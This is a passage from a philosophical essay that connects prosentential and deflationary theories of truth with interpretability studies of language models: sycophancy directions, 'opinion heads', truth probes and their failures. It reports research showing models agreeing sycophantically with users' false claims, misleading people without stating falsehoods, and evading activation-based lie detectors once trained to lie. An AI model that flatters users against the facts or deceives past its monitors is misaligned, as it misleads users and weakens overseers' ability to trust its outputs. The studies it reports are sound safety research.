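The comparison with another person makes sense when the user has no special knowledge, such as when guessing how a stranger's negotiation will end. It doesn't work for the lease, because the user has signed it and an unnamed person may never have seen it. In that case, a model should shift its answer more when the claim comes from the user, because the user's word is better evidence.

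Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first judge what kind of claim the user has made, with a separate label for personal experiences that nobody else can establish, such as the toothache. They don't assume that agreement is a fault. A reply counts against the model only if the claim needed correction or qualification and the model didn't provide it.

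In their tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised this inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A profile might contain evidence, such as the user being a solicitor, but an earlier conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, and it contained no information about the current user. An equally long analytical text slightly reduced it. At least some of the extra agreement therefore did not come from evidence for the claim, and since the claims stayed the same, it gives no reason to think that "true" had changed its meaning.

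## What happens inside a model when it agrees

A model might reply "That's true" out of politeness, poor calibration or an unusual use of "true", and the words are the same in each case. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also study the calculations that produce the reply.

### Activations, heads and directions

A network processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer adjusts. A layer usually has many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's activation at the final layer determines which token is likely to come next.

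Researchers often treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. To find a direction that goes with some behaviour, they can compare averages:

*direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it*

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would matter. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

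A direction in a model's activations can accompany a behaviour without helping to produce it. Researchers test whether it contributes by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They also use patching, in which they run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

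### Agreement with true and false claims

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares models' agreement with true claims and their agreement with false ones. In one example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The paper calls it sycophantic agreement if the model also says 5, and genuine agreement if the user says 6 and the model says 6. "Genuine" here means only that the user's claim was correct, not that the model was sincere or had checked anything.

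The main experiments used only questions the model could answer reliably. When nobody had stated an opinion, the model had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts, and the right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The activations came from the end of each reply.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, though they moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar pattern. In its early layers, a test based on these directions misclassified 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine and only 24 as disagreement. In its late layers,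 the test misclassified 749 as genuine.

Each kind of agreement could also be steered with little effect on the other. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while no other measured behaviour changed by more than about 1 point on average. Steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points, also with little effect on the other behaviours. Flattery had a third direction, nearly at right angles to both.

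One of the two replies agrees with a true claim, "18 − 12 = 6", and the other with a false one, "18 − 12 = 5". A network that has learned the answer might represent this difference whoever made the claim. The later layers could then combine a general signal for agreement with a signal for whether the stated answer matches the learned one, so the model may not have separate mechanisms for honest agreement and for flattering the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

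The result also can't extend to the lease example. By the paper's definition, the model's "That's true" is genuine agreement if the lease has no break clause and sycophantic agreement if it has one. The conversation is the same in both cases, so no measurement of the network's activations could distinguish them.

They also tried steering on harder questions, without checking whether the model knew the answers. In one, the user suggests that there is a secret military base under Denver airport. When they steered strongly in each direction, agreement with false claims ranged from 45.3% to 52.7%, and agreement with true claims from 6.0% to 6.3%. Steering still changed agreement with false claims more than agreement with true ones, but the effect was much smaller than on the easier questions.

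### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, investigated how a user's opinion changes the answers of three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They mostly used multiple-choice questions about science and medicine. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion.

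In one example, the right answer is (D), helium, but the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches to (B). Any switch from (D) to (B) would change some activations, so Chen and colleagues needed a comparison in which the letter changed for a reason other than the user's opinion. They swapped the labels, so that helium became (B), and gave no opinion. The model again answered (B), which was now correct.

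They then patched activations from the original run, in which the model had answered (D), into each of the other two. Let *d* be how much more strongly the model favours (D) than (B). For the run with an opinion, the effect of a patch is:

*recovery = (d after patching − d with the opinion) ÷ (d without the opinion − d with the opinion)*

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it completely undid the effect of the opinion. If *d* was 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the recovery would be 3 ÷ 6, or a half.

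In Llama, patching the last token's activation had almost no effect on the run with swapped labels until layer 17, where the model selects an answer and the effect rose sharply. In the run with an opinion, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. The user's opinion had therefore reached the last token before the model retrieved any answer, and it then influenced which one was retrieved.

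Chen and colleagues traced this early effect to a few attention heads, which they call opinion heads. They tested these heads by patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from the run without an opinion, and by ablation, which sets the output to zero and so also removes the head's other effects.

| Model | Largest gain in accuracy against a wrong opinion from ablating one head | Largest loss in accuracy without an opinion from ablating one head | Answers still following the opinion after patching several heads |
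|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 6 points | 13.5% (4 heads) |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 points | 4.9 points | 18.6% (10 heads) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points | 23.0% (10 heads) |

Chen and colleagues selected only questions where the answer followed the opinion before patching. In Llama, a few heads accounted for most of the effect, while in the other two models it was spread across more heads.

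To test whether the heads were only copying the letter "B" from the user's message, Chen and colleagues had the user describe the answer without naming it. The user chose "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important heads in Llama stayed the same. Eight of ten also stayed the same for trivia questions without answer options, and when the user gave the wrong answer only after the model had answered correctly.

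When the user pushed back without suggesting another answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the top ten heads in Llama were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. Mistral also used largely different heads for this kind of pushback. Gemma changed its answer too rarely to test.

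Llama already had most of its opinion heads before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Seven of the ten most important heads were the same before and after this training, but the top ten had more than twice as much effect afterward. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. This fits the suspicion that training on people's ratings encourages agreement, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ratings from that of the rest of the later training.

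### Whether this is inheritance from an antecedent

A prosentential theorist might hope that opinion heads implement anaphora, and one experiment by Chen and colleagues is encouraging. They took an opinion head's output from one trivia question and patched it into an unrelated question. If the head had carried the user's answer itself, say "Lisbon", "Lisbon" should have become much more likely as an answer to the second question. That is roughly what happened with the heads that retrieve answers, but with opinion heads the effect was only about a fifth as large.

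Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference to the user's answer, which later layers resolve using the rest of the prompt. This resembles Brandom's account, in which a listener first finds the antecedent and then works out what content the prosentence takes from it.

But the model in these experiments never had to use a prosentence. It completed the sentence "I believe the answer is (" with a letter or gave a trivia answer in its own words. When it answers "(B)", the list of options determines that it has said hydrogen, whether or not the user gave an opinion. The user's opinion affected which answer the model gave, not what the answer meant. Similarly, a diner may order the soup because her friend did, but her order gets its meaning from her friend's only if she says "same for me".

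The experiments also used only cases in which the model gave in to the user. On the prosentential theory, the user's claim is the antecedent of "That's false" as well as of "That's true". If opinion heads let a reply inherit its content from that claim, they should matter as much when the model rejects the claim as when it accepts it. If they mattered only when it accepted claims, they would have more to do with deference than with anaphora.

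A claim can cause a model's reply without being what the reply is about. Suppose a user says that the lease has no break clause and then that the deposit was £900, and the model answers "That's true." In English, "that" would normally refer to the claim about the deposit. If the activations behind the reply came almost entirely from the claim about the lease, we would naturally say that the model had mixed up the two claims. But if the meaning of the reply depended only on what caused it, the reply would have been about the lease, and there would have been no mix-up.

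*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses a similar requirement proposed by Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. Opinion heads seem to meet the first two conditions. To meet the third, they would have to be able to indicate (B) when the user had said (C), and it would have to make sense to call this an error.

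A better test of inheritance would have the user make two claims, one about a deposit and one about a lease, and the model reply "That's true." Researchers could patch the activations that seem to link the reply to one claim, then have the user ask "What's true?" If the patch reliably changed the model's answer from the deposit to the lease, the model would have something that connects the phrase with a particular claim and guides what it says next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that any of these words had a meaning, but comparing the model to the Magic 8 Ball would be much harder.

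### Signals that separate true statements from false ones

Other researchers look for activations that distinguish true statements from false ones, whether or not a user has made them. They usually train a probe, a small program that classifies a statement as true or false from the model's activations, without access to the text. If the probe succeeds, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth, at least for the statements in the test.

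Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." On scientific facts, the rebuilt probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," it was right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to its training raised its accuracy on the negated scientific facts to only 53% to 60%.

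They also tested a method that doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. It looks for scores that behave consistently when a statement is negated. If *p* is the probe's score for a statement and *q* is its score for the negation, training reduces this penalty:

*penalty = (1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²*

The first part of the penalty is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second part discourages the probe from giving both statements a score of 0.5. But a probe that gave 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would have no penalty. The method includes a step meant to keep the probe from using this difference, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes usually learned it anyway, and that the probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

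Better training data can deal with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem remains. Researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and these are usually also widely believed, easy to check online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe could detect any of these features instead of truth and still do well on the test. Consistency can't rule them out, because the probabilities of "true and widely believed" and its negation add up to 1, just as those of "true" and "not true" do.

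Two-category probes have a further problem with claims like the one about the lease, because they sort every statement into true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third category, "neither", for statements the model has too little information to judge. They tested 16 open models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including negated ones. For the third category, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

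Probes designed for two categories often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The new probe did better. It has three detectors, one for each category, and uses every token instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in" can't be true or false until the sentence names a country. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so the models do not place statements on a single scale from false to true.

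Steering the models along the direction for "true" changed the probability of a correct ending more than that of a random ending of the same length. This effect was nearly three times as large as with the simplest of the older probes.

The third category's name, "neither," is slightly misleading because it could be read as "neither true nor false." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put a statement there when the model's information doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. The claim about the lease would belong there before the user said anything, but it could still be true.

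It is also unclear whether the probe would classify the lease claim as "neither". The detector for "neither" might be responding to strange names such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", and every word in "Your March lease has no break clause" is familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements may not capture how models represent what they haven't learned, and they tested single statements, not conversations. A very useful test would be to run the probe while a model writes "That's true" about a lease it had no access to. If the probe showed "neither", the software could warn the user that the model had no independent grounds for agreeing.

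A detector that looked only for false statements would not be enough for this. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. If the lease has no break clause, the reply "That's true" is correct but can leave the user thinking that the model has checked. *Did you lie* reports that even for outright lies, activation-based detectors became much less accurate when researchers had trained a model to lie instead of just telling it to.

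### Whether truth explains anything

Suppose researchers find a signal that reliably separates true statements from false ones in every subject, and that models use it in generating text. This seems to be a problem for deflationists, who say that truth doesn't explain anything. A network that could detect truth, as it might detect whether a sentence is in French, would seem to be detecting a property that they say isn't there.

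An argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) supports this objection. The paper proposes four tests for whether an internal signal counts as something like a belief. The signal should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to know, consistent across sentences that mean the same thing, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy because they want beliefs to explain why models perform so well: "True beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success."

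Deflationists can treat this as they treat Smith's trip to the concert. A model that represents Paris as being in France gives the right answer because Paris is in France. A model that represents 7 + 8 as 15 gives the right answer because 7 + 8 is 15. To cover every such case at once, people say that the model succeeds because its beliefs are true, but we can state the signal's reliability without "true":

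*∀p (if the signal is on for the claim that p, then p)*

The instance about Paris relates the signal to geography, and others relate it to arithmetic or medicine, but none of them mentions a property of truth.

Critics can reply that the generalisation explains something the separate cases don't, namely that the model would have done equally well with different questions. That is an advantage, but it may come from the generality and not from truth. Grover and colleagues compare prosentences to the word "or". Without "or", it would be hard to say that an alarm goes off whenever there is smoke or heat, yet nobody thinks "or" stands for something in the room that sets off the alarm. They think prosentences likewise let people say things they otherwise couldn't, without introducing a new property.

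Deflationists have a harder time explaining why a single signal should go with so many unrelated facts. If Paris being in France and 7 + 8 being 15 have nothing interesting in common, it seems odd that a network should treat them alike. The likely explanation is that the network's training text supports both claims, which gives them something in common. If most of that text had put Paris in Belgium, we would expect the signal to be on for the claim that Paris is in Belgium.

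The signal would then track truth only where the text did. We would explain why the text is usually right about cities by talking about maps and travellers, and why it is right about sums by talking about counting. This seems to me the right kind of explanation, and it doesn't require a general property of truth.

Correspondence theorists can accept all these facts and say that the text is usually right because it corresponds to how things are. A truth signal inside a model wouldn't settle their dispute with prosentential theorists, since both sides would expect the same activations.

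### Truth as a technical term

Grover and colleagues' theory covers ordinary talk. They allow that philosophers can define a technical property of sentences, use the word "true" for it and report which sentences have it. They object only to the idea that the definition captures a property people were already ascribing when they said "That's true."

Prosentential theorists accept that there are good questions about how language relates to the world. Someone can ask how "Snow is white" relates to the world when snow is white, and then use "true" to ask the same thing about sentences in general. Researchers who use probes ask a similar question about activations, and the prosentential theory gives them no reason to avoid it.

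Suppose a developer puts a light next to each of a chatbot's replies. It turns green when a probe's score for "true" is above 0.9 and amber when the probe shows "neither". The developer could call a reply "true" whenever its light is green, and this would be a legitimate technical property. But if a user says the lease has no break clause and the model replies "That's true", the reply is true in the ordinary sense as long as the lease has no break clause, even if the light is amber.
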